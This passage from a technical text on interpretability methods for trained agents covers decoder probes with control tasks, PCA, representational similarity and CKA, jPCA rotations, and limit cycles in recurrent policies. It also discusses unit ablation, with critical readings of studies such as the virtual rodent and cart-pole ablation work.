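The map decoder was a non-linear network, which can find patterns that a linear decoder misses but can also compute things that the agent never computed. For example, if the pole-balancing agent's 64 hidden units preserve all four of its inputs, a large enough decoder could recover the inputs, learn the physics of the pole, and predict the pole's angle 20 steps ahead for any fixed sequence of pushes. The predictions would be accurate even if the agent only pushed towards the side where the pole was falling.

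There is a general reason for this. A recurrent network that starts each episode in the same state computes its activations entirely from the observations and actions it has received, so the activations can't contain more information about any variable $y$ than that history does:

$$I(y;\, h_t) \;\le\; I(y;\; o_1,\ldots,o_t,\; a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

An unlimited decoder would therefore do at least as well with the raw history as with the activations. When a limited decoder does better with the activations, it is because the network has put the information into a form that the decoder can use. This is why investigators usually prefer linear decoders, and why a decoding result always depends on the type of decoder.

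Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a decoder contributes. They worked with language models, training decoders to name the part of speech of each word from the model's internal activity. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have learned these labels because the researchers invented them afterwards, so a decoder can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity in their sense, which is different from a unit's selectivity for a variable, is the difference

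$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Linear and non-linear decoders predicted parts of speech almost equally well, but the non-linear ones were much better at predicting the random labels. The non-linear decoders' high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence that the language model itself had organised words that way.

An investigator can adapt this control to the pole agent by dividing each of its four inputs into five ranges, which gives 625 combinations, and randomly assigning each combination a "yes" or "no". Suppose a linear decoder identifies which side the pole is falling towards with 92% accuracy and the random labels with 55%, while a large non-linear decoder scores 95% and 88%. The linear decoder's selectivity is 37 points and the non-linear decoder's is 7. The non-linear decoder's extra 3 points on the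 real question could easily come from its ability to memorise. The control needs combinations that occur in both the training and the test episodes, because a decoder can't predict the random label of a combination that was missing from its training data.

A control task measures the decoder's capacity, so high selectivity doesn't show that the agent uses the variable. Even a linear decoder can read information that has no effect on the next action. If the policy output is a linear layer with weights $W$, any change $\delta$ to the activations for which $W\delta = 0$ leaves the action probabilities at that step unchanged. With 64 hidden units and two action outputs, at least 62 of the 64 independent directions in the activations have this property. A decoder can use all 64, so it could find the cart's position in a direction that doesn't affect those probabilities.

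## Describing the geometry and dynamics of population activity

Investigators can only decode variables they have thought of. Other methods start from the activity itself and describe how many directions it varies in, which situations produce similar patterns, and how the pattern changes from moment to moment. In a layer of 64 units, the activations at one step are a point in a 64-dimensional space, and an episode is a path through that space.

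### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points spread out most. The investigator subtracts each unit's average activation and arranges the results in a matrix $X$, with one row per step and one column per unit. The first principal component is the direction $w$, a list of one weight per unit, that maximises the spread:

$$w_1 = \underset{\lVert w\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\ \lVert Xw\rVert^2$$

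Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. If three components account for 95% of the variance, the 64 units mostly rise and fall in three fixed patterns, and a three-dimensional plot shows most of the variation in the layer's activity.

A unit's variance can be a poor guide to its effect on the agent's behavior. A unit that swings between −1 and 1 with some detail of the background contributes far more variance than a unit that moves between 0 and 0.1 and determines which way the agent pushes. PCA will weight the first unit heavily in its leading components, and a plot of those components may leave out the second.

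The plots can also look orderly when the units' activity is unrelated. If many units each follow an independent random walk, the first principal component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth parabola. The slow drift that makes single units look tuned therefore also makes a population seem to follow a simple path.

### Similarity matrices and CKA

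Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by which situations each treats as alike. Take a layer of two units in an agent that controls a simulated rat. The investigator averages each unit's activation while the rat walks, runs and rears up on its hind legs, then subtracts the unit's mean over the three behaviours. Unit 1 is left with 1, 1 and −2, and unit 2 with 1, −1 and 0. Multiplying two behaviours' activations unit by unit and adding the products gives their similarity:

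| | Walking | Running | Rearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Running | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Rearing | −2 | −2 | 4 |

This layer's activity is more similar between walking and running than between either of them and rearing. Because the matrix has one row per behaviour rather than per unit, the investigator can compare it with one from a larger layer, a brain, or measurements of the movement itself.

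Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) turns that comparison into a number. If $X$ and $Y$ have one row per behaviour and every column has an average of zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $XX^\top$ is the similarity matrix, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score stays the same if we rotate the axes of either space or multiply all its activations by the same number.

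The investigator could compare the toy layer with two features of the rat's movement. Head height, which after centring is −1, −1 and 2, has a CKA of 0.95 with the layer. Gait, which distinguishes only walking from running (1, −1 and 0), has a CKA of 0.32. Tripling the activations of unit 2 lowers the CKA for head height to 0.32 and raises it for gait to 0.95. The same information is still available to the next layer, which could cancel the tripling by dividing its weights on unit 2 by three. A linear decoder could read both features before and after the change.

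CKA therefore measures which features dominate the activity, and a feature can be fully present without dominating. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds the weighted sums of two sets of activations that correlate best with each other. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the result, so CCA gives both features a correlation of 1 in both versions of the layer. But with only three behaviours and two units, it would give any feature a correlation of 1, even a meaningless one. The two measures can disagree completely about the same layer, and investigators need to decide whether scale should count before they can learn much from whether the measures agree.

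A CKA of zero is also the wrong baseline. For independent random data with $n$ behaviours, $p$ units and $q$ features, the score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(n+p)(n+q)}}$$

With 50 behaviours, 128 units and 30 features, the score expected by chance is 0.52. Real activity usually varies in far fewer directions than it has units, which lowers the chance score. With ten equally strong directions on each side, it would be 0.17. Two layers can therefore have different scores only because one has higher dimensionality. Shuffling the behaviour labels in one matrix and recomputing the score gives each layer its own baseline.

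### The virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) made the fullest early use of these methods on a single agent in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*. They asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a virtual rodent. They chose it as a deliberate contrast to Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, because neuroscientists had designed their methods for systems that sense and act. Lindsay and colleagues later compared the virtual rodent's visual network with networks trained on other objectives.

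The researchers measured laboratory rats and built a body with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. Simulated tendons move several joints of the tail, spine and neck together. The agent sees through a 64-by-64-pixel camera on its head and senses its joint angles and velocities, the contact of its paws with the ground, and which way is up.

One network had to learn four tasks. In the first three, the rodent had to run along a corridor at a target speed while jumping the gaps in the floor, collect blue orbs in a maze, and climb out of a hilly bowl. In the fourth, adapted from an experiment with real rats, it had to touch an orb with a forepaw and touch it again 800 milliseconds later, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds. The agent wasn't told which task it was in and had to infer this from what it saw.

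Visual and bodily inputs fed a recurrent LSTM layer called the core, which learned only by helping the value function predict future reward. The core's output also went to the policy module, a stack of one to three further LSTM layers that chose the movements, but the researchers blocked the policy's learning signal from reaching the core. The policy module also received the body's signals and the encoded image directly.

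Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials of each task for each version of the network. Activity in core units mostly fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and activity in policy units over less than a second. Some of this difference comes from the training. Value changes slowly when the next reward is seconds away, whereas the simulated rodent repeats its galloping stride four or five times a second, as a real rat does.

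RSA normally compares responses to separate stimuli, such as pictures, but movement is continuous. To handle this, the researchers described the movement with several sets of features, including joint angles, actuator forces, fast movement (5 to 25 cycles per second) and slow movement (0.3 to 5). For each set, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the time steps into 50 groups, averaged the layer's activity within each group, and computed CKA between the activity and the features.

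The policy layers matched fast movement better than the core did. The core matched movement moderately, and it matched slow features better than fast ones. This held for most versions of the network. In networks with three policy layers, the first layer matched slow features more strongly and the last layer matched fast features more strongly, as one would expect if each layer turned a general instruction into a more detailed one.

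The match with forces was weak even in the last policy layer, so Merel and colleagues concluded that the network mainly represents behaviour. They describe the strength of such a match as directly reflecting what a linear decoder could distinguish, but the tripled unit in the toy layer shows that it need not. The last policy layer determines the commands sent to the actuators, so it must contain information about those commands in some form. Merel and colleagues also appear to have analysed the LSTM's cell state rather than its output, where the forces might be more prominent. A low CKA is good evidence that forces account for little of the layer's variation, but the layer could still represent them. The study also gives no baseline from shuffled behaviours. The comparison between layers needs one because the core and policy layers may differ in dimensionality.

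### The same movement in different tasks

The researchers then tested whether the network's activity during a behaviour such as running was the same in every task. They compared each layer's similarity matrices between pairs of tasks, using only behaviours that occurred in both. Activity in the last policy layer was organised similarly in the maze and the two-tap task, and in the maze and the corridor. The organisation of activity in the core differed from task to task. Networks with a single policy layer showed more similarity across tasks than deeper ones, and Merel and colleagues attribute this to the shallower networks' smaller capacity.

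They interpret this as a core that encodes the context and a policy that reuses a common set of movements. That may be right, but the inputs could produce much of the same pattern. The core receives the image, and a corridor, a maze, a bowl and an open field look different. The policy layers receive joint angles and velocities directly, and these are similar whenever the agent runs, whatever the setting. Giving an untrained network the same recorded inputs would show how much of the sharing existed before learning.

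### Sequences and rotations

When the rodent performed the two taps, units in every layer reached their peak activity one after another, and together their peaks covered the whole interval. Sorting any set of units by peak time produces a diagonal band in a plot, even if the peaks are noise, so such plots need a control. As a control for running, Merel and colleagues sorted the units by their peak times in one task and plotted them in the same order for the other tasks. The band largely remained.

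The activity of individual units also varied less during the sequences between the two taps than before or after them. The units have no internal noise, so the variation must come from randomness in the agent's movements, which affects the units through sensory input. The lower variation between the taps suggests that the agent moves more consistently when timing matters.

To describe the change over time without choosing a behaviour first, the researchers turned to jPCA, a method that Churchland and colleagues had introduced in 2012 for the motor cortex of monkeys. It reduces the activity to its first six principal components $x$ and fits the equation

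$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M = -M^\top$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$. The condition on $M$ forces $x^\top M x$ to be zero, so the fitted motion is always at right angles to the current state. The state then circles the origin without getting any closer or further away. The eigenvalues of $M$ come in pairs $\pm i\omega$, each of which defines a plane and a frequency of rotation, $\omega/2\pi$. Six components give three planes.

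Rotations were slower in the core than in the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the plane with the fastest rotation in the policy layers followed the phase of running, and the second fastest followed the phase of the tapping sequence. In the core, the plane with the fastest rotation accompanied the approach to reward, and the second fastest accompanied the switch from running to tapping.

jPCA fits rotations to whatever it receives, so finding planes is no discovery. What matters is how much of the change in activity the rotation predicts, and how much more a matrix $M$ without the restriction would predict. Merel and colleagues report instead that each plane holds a large share of the variance. But the planes span the same space as the first six principal components, so together they are bound to hold a lot of variance even if the state doesn't rotate in them.

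Another reason to expect rotation at the stride frequency is that the policy layers receive each leg's angle and velocity. As a leg swings back and forth, its angle roughly follows a sine and its velocity a cosine, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. A unit that only passed these inputs on would therefore contribute to a rotation.

The original finding in monkeys seemed more remarkable, because reaching for a target is not a rhythmic movement. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, reanalyzed the data from 218 neurons recorded under 108 reaching conditions. They sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked and found that the neurons fired in roughly the same order in every condition. A consistent order is enough to produce a rotation, because neurons that peak at different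 times are out of phase, as the leg's angle and velocity are.

They then simulated 218 neurons with no motor properties. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity one millisecond after the previous neuron, forming a wave, and the height of each bump varied randomly across conditions. jPCA produced circular trajectories when the wave started at different times in different conditions, but not when all the neurons peaked together.

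That proviso applies because jPCA, by default, subtracts each neuron's average over conditions. If the wave is identical in every condition, the subtraction removes it and leaves little but noise. When Lebedev and colleagues turned this step off, every simulation with a sequence produced circles. Investigators who use the default can therefore miss a regular rotation, as well as read too much into an unremarkable one.

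Other trained networks support the link between rotations and sequential activity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) found strong rotations in a recurrent network trained on a decision task and called them a by-product of sequential activity. *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2018) trained a motor controller by deep reinforcement learning and found rotations of one frequency, with a different starting phase and size for each target. These rotations resemble the results from motor cortex, but so would the activity of almost any network whose units peak in a fixed order. According to *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024), researchers have also applied jPCA to visual and prefrontal cortex and to tasks such as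 estimating time. This wider use makes it harder to treat rotation as specific to motor control.

Rotations and sequences are both valid descriptions of the same pattern, so they should not be counted as separate findings. Merel and colleagues say the rotations in the rodent probably reflect the sequences they had already described. The slower rotations of the core likewise repeat what the timescales of its units had shown. To test whether rotations reveal anything more, an investigator can generate artificial recordings that are random except that they match the real activity's smoothness over time and its correlations between units and between conditions. If jPCA fits the real activity no better than the artificial recordings, those simpler properties are enough to explain the rotation.

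### Clamping and replaying the rodent's activity

These results all describe activity, but Merel and colleagues also manipulated it in the two-tap task. They chose two agents trained from different seeds, each with its own habitual way of reaching the orb, such as jumping with a spin or rearing up. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during that behaviour and clamped the highest-ranked units to their mean values between the taps.

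Clamping 64 units of the last policy layer, half of the layer, stopped the agent from performing the spinning jump properly. With core units clamped, the agent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. At several numbers of clamped units, success fell less for the core than for the policy layer. This is consistent with the core influencing where the behaviour is directed and the policy producing it. However, clamping half of the last layer before the actuators would probably disrupt any complex movement. Clamping 64 randomly chosen policy units would show whether the units selected by ranking had a special role.

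The researchers also tried to evoke behaviour, much as physiologists do by stimulating cortex with an electrode. They averaged a layer's cell states over many natural spins, then replayed this sequence in the network while the agent was doing something else. This sometimes made the agent spin, depending on its posture and what it was doing, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the actuators. Replaying core activity rarely caused a spin, but it did cause sporadic dashes that resembled the agent's usual way of searching the maze. The dashes are suggestive because simply overloading the network would be unlikely to produce a recognisable searching movement, but the perturbation experiments used only two seeds, too few to show how common the effect is.

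Merel and colleagues point out that their study also tests the analysis methods. They had trained the core to predict reward and the policy layers to move the body, and their analyses recovered that division of labour without using it as an input. This is reassuring because many methods for analysing brains have never been tested on a case with a known answer. However, the test was fairly easy, because the people interpreting the results knew the design and few pairs of layers in an agent learn from such different objectives. A harder test would be to run the same analyses on an agent whose layers all learned from both objectives, and check whether the analyses showed a division that nobody had built in. Later researchers ran a different kind of test, comparing a virtual rodent's activity with recordings from real rats.

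### Closed loops in recurrent policies

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a pattern that appeared in every type of recurrent agent trained for the study. The agents differed in task (small mazes and Procgen games), recurrent architecture (a plain recurrent network, gated recurrent units, and Mamba, a newer design) and training method (PPO and an evolution strategy). Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. Its position returned to the start after each success, but its recurrent state carried over.

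Once an agent had settled on a route, its recurrent state traced a closed loop, ending each episode almost exactly where it had begun. Li and colleagues identify these loops as limit cycles, closed paths that attract nearby paths. To test for attraction, they ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured how the gap $\delta$ between them changed over $K = 1{,}000$ steps. In essence, the measure is

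$$\lambda \approx \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

which is negative if the gap shrinks. It was mostly negative in trained agents and positive in networks with random weights. Larger disturbances to the recurrent state also died away in most tasks. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games in which enemies or fish keep moving whatever the agent does.

The researchers' own mathematics explains why a loop should appear. An agent that repeats its route receives the same observations in every episode. Suppose each step of the network shrinks the gap between any two recurrent states in some region by at least a factor $c$ below 1. Then a whole episode of $T$ steps, which takes state $h$ to $S(h)$, satisfies

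$$\lVert S(h)-S(h')\rVert \le c^{T}\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

With $c = 0.9$ and 50 steps, less than 1% of the gap is left after one episode. As long as the state stays in that region, it must converge to a single repeating path, so we learn little from the loop itself beyond the fact that the behaviour repeats. The shrinking, which the theorem assumes and the experiments measured, is more interesting. But the comparison with random networks is weaker than it looks, because a random recurrent network damps disturbances if its weights are small and amplifies them if they are large. The result for untrained networks therefore depends on how the researchers set the starting weights.

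Li and colleagues answer the charge of triviality with another experiment. They repeatedly fed a trained network the observations from one repeated route, starting from 100,000 random states, and its activity settled into many different loops. Most of these loops would have produced the wrong actions, so an agent in such a state would leave the route and stop receiving those observations. Only a few clusters of loops produced the actions that keep the agent on the route.

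This shows that repeated input alone doesn't determine the loop. It also suggests that the loop the network is in could serve as the agent's memory, since the same observations can lead to different actions in different loops. Untrained networks had no such self-sustaining loops, but this is less informative because there is no reason an untrained network should reproduce a trained agent's actions, whatever its dynamics.

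The researchers also compared the arrangement of the loops with the arrangement of the routes. They represented each loop by its average recurrent state and each route by a map whose intensity faded with distance from the path. Using 20,000 loops per setting, they found canonical correlations above 0.7 in all ten directions they examined. The correlation between route distances and loop distances varied more across settings: it was 0.95 for a Mamba agent in the maze, 0.85 for a Mamba agent in the game Jumper, and 0.75 for a gated recurrent agent in Jumper. All three agents encode the routes well by the first measure, but the gated recurrent agent preserves their spacing much less faithfully by the second, which depends on scale.

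As a control, Li and colleagues generated random states that would produce the correct actions, and the canonical correlations fell sharply after the first three directions. But those states did not depend on the agent's observations. Different routes yield different observations, which could shift even an untrained network's average state in different directions. A better control would be to feed the same observations to an untrained network.

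Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention on one maze agent with gated recurrent units. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route when it started from a blank state, but about 50 when it started from a state saved after it had settled. It still needed about 50 when the researchers kept only the directions most correlated with the routes and randomised everything else. When they randomised only those directions, it needed about 250 again. This slowdown can't be a general effect of adding noise, because randomising the rest did no harm. The agent evidently uses information in those directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also uses their geometry, with similar routes stored close together. Researchers could test this by starting the agent from a state halfway between those for two routes and checking whether it takes a route between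 them.

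## Ablating units and reading the damage

Ablation tests whether an agent's behaviour relies on particular units. The outcome depends on which units the investigator removes, how many, and what value replaces their activations.

### Replacing an activation

The next layer still needs a number from an ablated unit. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean activation, and its activation at some other, randomly chosen moment (resample ablation). For a unit with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change in its output is

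$$\text{zero: } \mu^2+\sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{another moment: } 2\sigma^2$$

Suppose a unit's output has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Zeroing the unit shifts its output by about 50 standard deviations at every step, an average squared change of 25.01. Clamping the output to its mean removes only its variation, an average squared change of 0.01, and resampling it gives 0.02. If the agent fails after zeroing but not after mean-clamping, it depended on the constant 5, not on how the unit's output varied with the situation.

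Clamping units to their mean activation can do more damage than zeroing them, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found with an image classifier in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. One possible reason is that many such units output 0 for most images. A unit that is 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Clamping it to 1 changes its output for every image, while zeroing it changes its output for only a tenth of them.

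Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement value can do damage. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant $a^*$ that leaves the network's predictions closest to the originals:

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)$$

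Here $M(x)$ is the intact network's prediction for input $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. In a test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, the model had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as mean-clamping and 18% as much as resampling. None of these replacements carries information about the sentence, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of the network, so the percentages may not apply to single units in an agent.

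When adapting the method to an agent, investigators should choose the constant that best preserves the original action probabilities on recorded observations. A constant chosen to maximise reward could improve the agent in some other way and hide the damage from the ablation. If investigators resample instead, drawing a new value at each step makes a slowly drifting unit jump about, so it is better to copy a continuous stretch of the unit's activity from another episode, which preserves the drift.

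Damage can also build up over an episode, since one wrong action leads to observations that the intact agent would never have encountered. To measure the immediate effect, the investigator can feed the intact agent's recorded observations to the ablated network and count how many actions change. The investigator can then let the ablated agent act for itself to see how the damage accumulates.

### Redundant units and unfamiliar inputs

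Suppose an agent should push right when a signal is +1 and left when it is −1. Units A and B both equal the signal. Unit C stays near 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its variations are unrelated to the signal. The agent pushes right whenever A + B + C is greater than 5. With all three units working, the sum is close to 7 or 3, and the agent always pushes in the correct direction.

| Ablation | Correct pushes |
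|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A set to zero | 100% |
| B set to zero | 100% |
| A and B set to zero | 50% |
| C set to zero | 50% |
| C set to its mean | 100% |

A and B carry the only relevant information, but each covers for the loss of the other, so zeroing just one of them has no visible effect. C contributes only a constant, but without it the sum is 2 or −2, far outside the range it had during training, and the agent always pushes left. An investigator who zeroed units one at a time would therefore conclude that A and B do nothing and that C is essential.

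*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for hidden backups such as B, developed for language models. The investigator first removes a primary set of units $S$, then measures how much more a further unit $u$ matters than it did before:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the network's outputs when only $u$ is removed, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when $u$ is removed after $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change. If we measure the effect by accuracy in the toy network, B scores 50 points once A is gone, because removing B then lowers accuracy by 50 points instead of zero. A truly irrelevant unit would score zero. Testing every pair of units would also find B, but a layer of 400 units has 79,800 pairs.

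Dropout encourages redundancy, because a network that loses random units during training performs better if several units carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues found that classifiers trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the fraction of units ablated exceeded the fraction dropped during training.

Activations that the network doesn't normally produce can also make an ablation look harmless when it isn't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. Sometimes this makes no difference, but it can activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the resulting behaviour is then weak evidence of how the intact network works.

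### Random units and double dissociation

If removing 20 units tuned to food stops an agent from foraging, the investigator needs to ablate many random sets of 20 units from the same layer, because removing any 20 might have the same effect. With 100 random sets, a tuned set that does more damage than all of them has a p-value of about 0.01. The random units should also be about as active and as variable as the tuned ones, since removing nearly silent units is a weak control. Banino and colleagues used a demanding control, comparing the loss of grid-like units with the loss of other units that had several firing fields.

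Even with this control, damage to one task may only show that the task is fragile. For example, if an agent forages and avoids predators, removing set A might halve its foraging score without affecting its escapes, possibly because foraging needs nearly all of the layer and escape needs only a small part. But if removing set B halves the escapes and leaves foraging intact, fragility can't explain both results, because foraging would have to be both more and less fragile than escape. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is evidence that the sets contribute differently to the two tasks, provided that the investigator chose them using one group of episodes and measured the damage on another.

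*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large comparison of this kind. For each domain of tasks, the researchers selected the 0.1% of a language model's neurons that contributed most. Removing a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than removing another domain's neurons did, and more than it lowered accuracy in other domains. The pattern was the same whether they zeroed the activations, clamped them to their means or replaced them with activations from altered inputs. They also tested it against 10,000 random reassignments of tasks to domains. These are differences of degree, so they don't show that each set of neurons serves only one domain.

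### Ablations in three control agents

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) carried out an early systematic ablation study of deep reinforcement learning agents. They used three control tasks, which were cart-pole balancing, cart-pole swing-up and pendulum swing-up. In cart-pole swing-up, the pole starts hanging down, and the agent has to swing it up before balancing it. In pendulum swing-up, there is no cart, and the agent turns the pendulum directly.

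The researchers trained one agent per task for 800,000 steps with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as the strength of a push. Each policy network was feedforward, with 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. They then zeroed between 5% and 90% of the units in one layer at a time. They chose the units with a sliding window, silencing a block of consecutively numbered units, then shifting the block by ten units and repeating until the end of the layer.

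| Task | Damage to layer one | Damage to layer two |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Return falls steadily as more units go | Return falls sharply after small ablations |
| Pendulum swing-up | Return falls steadily as more units go | Little effect up to 33% |
| Cart-pole balancing | Generally no effect up to 50% | Return falls sharply after small ablations |

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the balancing agent tolerated so much damage because its first layer had spare capacity or redundant units. The score may also have hidden some damage, since an agent that wobbles more but never drops the pole can still collect the full reward. Layer normalisation, which both layers used, could also have helped the agent. It rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, so if it acted on the summed inputs to layer two, it would have partly restored the scale lost when half of layer one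 was silenced.

Some ablations raised the return in the swing-up tasks. Meyes and colleagues propose that certain units compete, so removing one side helps. That is possible, but a few of the dozens of ablations may have beaten the baseline by luck. A pendulum that starts near the top also gets a higher return than one that starts at the bottom, so the comparison is only fair if runs with and without ablation begin from the same states. Repeating the best ablations on new episodes would show whether the gains are real.

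In the table, damage to layer one hurt both agents that had to swing something up, and damage to layer two hurt both agents that had to control a cart. The researchers drew the bolder conclusion that layer one encodes how to swing up and layer two encodes how to control the cart.

The results from the pendulum and balancing agents look like a double dissociation, but the agents are different networks whose first layers need not correspond. With only one agent per task, another seed could have produced a different pattern. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in what the agent observes.

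The cart-pole swing-up agent allows a better test because it has to both swing the pole up and balance it. Investigators can start it with the pole hanging down or already upright, and check whether damage to layer one spoils only the swing-up and damage to layer two only the balancing. Two of Meyes and colleagues' own examples count against this simple division. When part of either layer was silenced, the agent still swung the pole up but then lost control of it. With the damage in layer one, it held the pole up briefly before dropping it.

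The sliding window adds a difficulty of its own. In a brain, neighbouring cells often have similar properties, so a lesion to one spot removes a meaningful group. In a fully connected layer, the numbering of the units is arbitrary. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the layer, $\phi$ is the non-linear function applied to each unit, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units, then

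$$W_2P^\top\,\phi(PW_1x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$$

so the reordered network computes exactly the same thing. A window of 20 neighbouring units is in effect a random set of 20. That makes the study a reasonable measure of how much damage each layer tolerates, but not of where a function sits within the layer. The windows also overlap heavily. In layer one, neighbouring windows of 120 units share 110, so the 29 ablations of this size are far from 29 independent samples.

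### Changed correlations after damage

Meyes and colleagues also correlated each unit's activation with the agent's action over an episode. In the intact cart-pole swing-up agent, most of these correlations were weak. Silencing units 100 to 119 of layer one made the agent fail, and the remaining units' correlations with the action became stronger and more varied. The researchers concluded that success depends on units contributing jointly, with none specialising in one direction of movement.

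But silencing units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, and this time the mean and variance of the correlations were small. The researchers extended their hypothesis to cover low values as well as high ones, which makes it harder to refute. In the pendulum task the relation reversed, and ablations that strengthened the correlations were associated with higher returns.

The changed correlations are more likely a result of the failure than its cause. Units in the first layer receive only the observation, so zeroing the outputs of 20 of them doesn't change how the other 380 respond to any given observation. Their correlations with the action can change only because the agent acts differently and so observes different things. An agent whose pole is spinning will produce different correlations from one whose pole is upright, whatever caused the spin.

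While the intact agent balanced the pole, its activity switched between two separate paths on a two-dimensional map. A feedforward network always produces identical activations for identical observations, so the two paths must reflect differences in the observations, such as which way the pole was falling. This rules out the explanation Meyes and colleagues proposed, that one state could evoke different activity depending on when it occurred.

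### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the more selective units of an image classifier are also the more important ones. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class of image and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then zeroed each unit and measured how much the network's error grew.

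In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Part of this negative correlation reflects depth, because selectivity rose in later layers while the damage from ablation fell. When the researchers examined each layer separately, they found a negative relation mostly in the early layers and none in the later ones.

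Several researchers questioned how widely this result holds. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes without much effect on overall accuracy. If a network recognises 100 classes and an ablation cuts accuracy on one of them from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. As a control, the researchers removed randomly chosen mixtures of units, and the damage was less concentrated on particular classes. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes removing more and more units from one layer in order of their selectivity. Selective units generally mattered more than others in the same layer, except in layers where the units were highly redundant.

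An agent's total return can hide damage in the same way that overall accuracy can. Ablating a unit that matters only when a predator is close may hardly change the average return if predators are rare. Scoring each kind of situation separately would reveal the damage.

Ablating a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) addressed this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the results as showing that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse.

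Researchers also use the word "ablation" for training an agent without one of its parts. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares nine recurrent agents with nine in which a non-recurrent layer replaced the LSTM. The task was to judge the direction of moving dots. The agents without recurrence learned it faster, and their choices were about as sensitive to the strength of the motion as those of the recurrent agents. The non-recurrent agents' activity suggested that they waited for a moment of extreme motion instead of accumulating evidence. Silencing the LSTM in a trained agent would probably have ruined its choices, even though an agent can learn the task without one.

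### Hold and proceed units

A more recent experiment tests whether tuned units matter more than random ones in cooperating agents. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of recurrent agents to coordinate across a barrier. Each agent had to reach its own port and "poke" it within two steps of its partner. The reward was 4 points for a joint success, −0.5 for a miss and −0.1 for every step.

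The researchers picked out two groups of units by their tuning. "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were near their ports, and "hold" units were more active when the agent was near its port but its partner was far from its own. They then removed up to 20 units from each group in ten pairs of agents. Removing units from either group reduced joint successes, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. The result didn't change when they removed enough random units to match the variance of the tuned ones.

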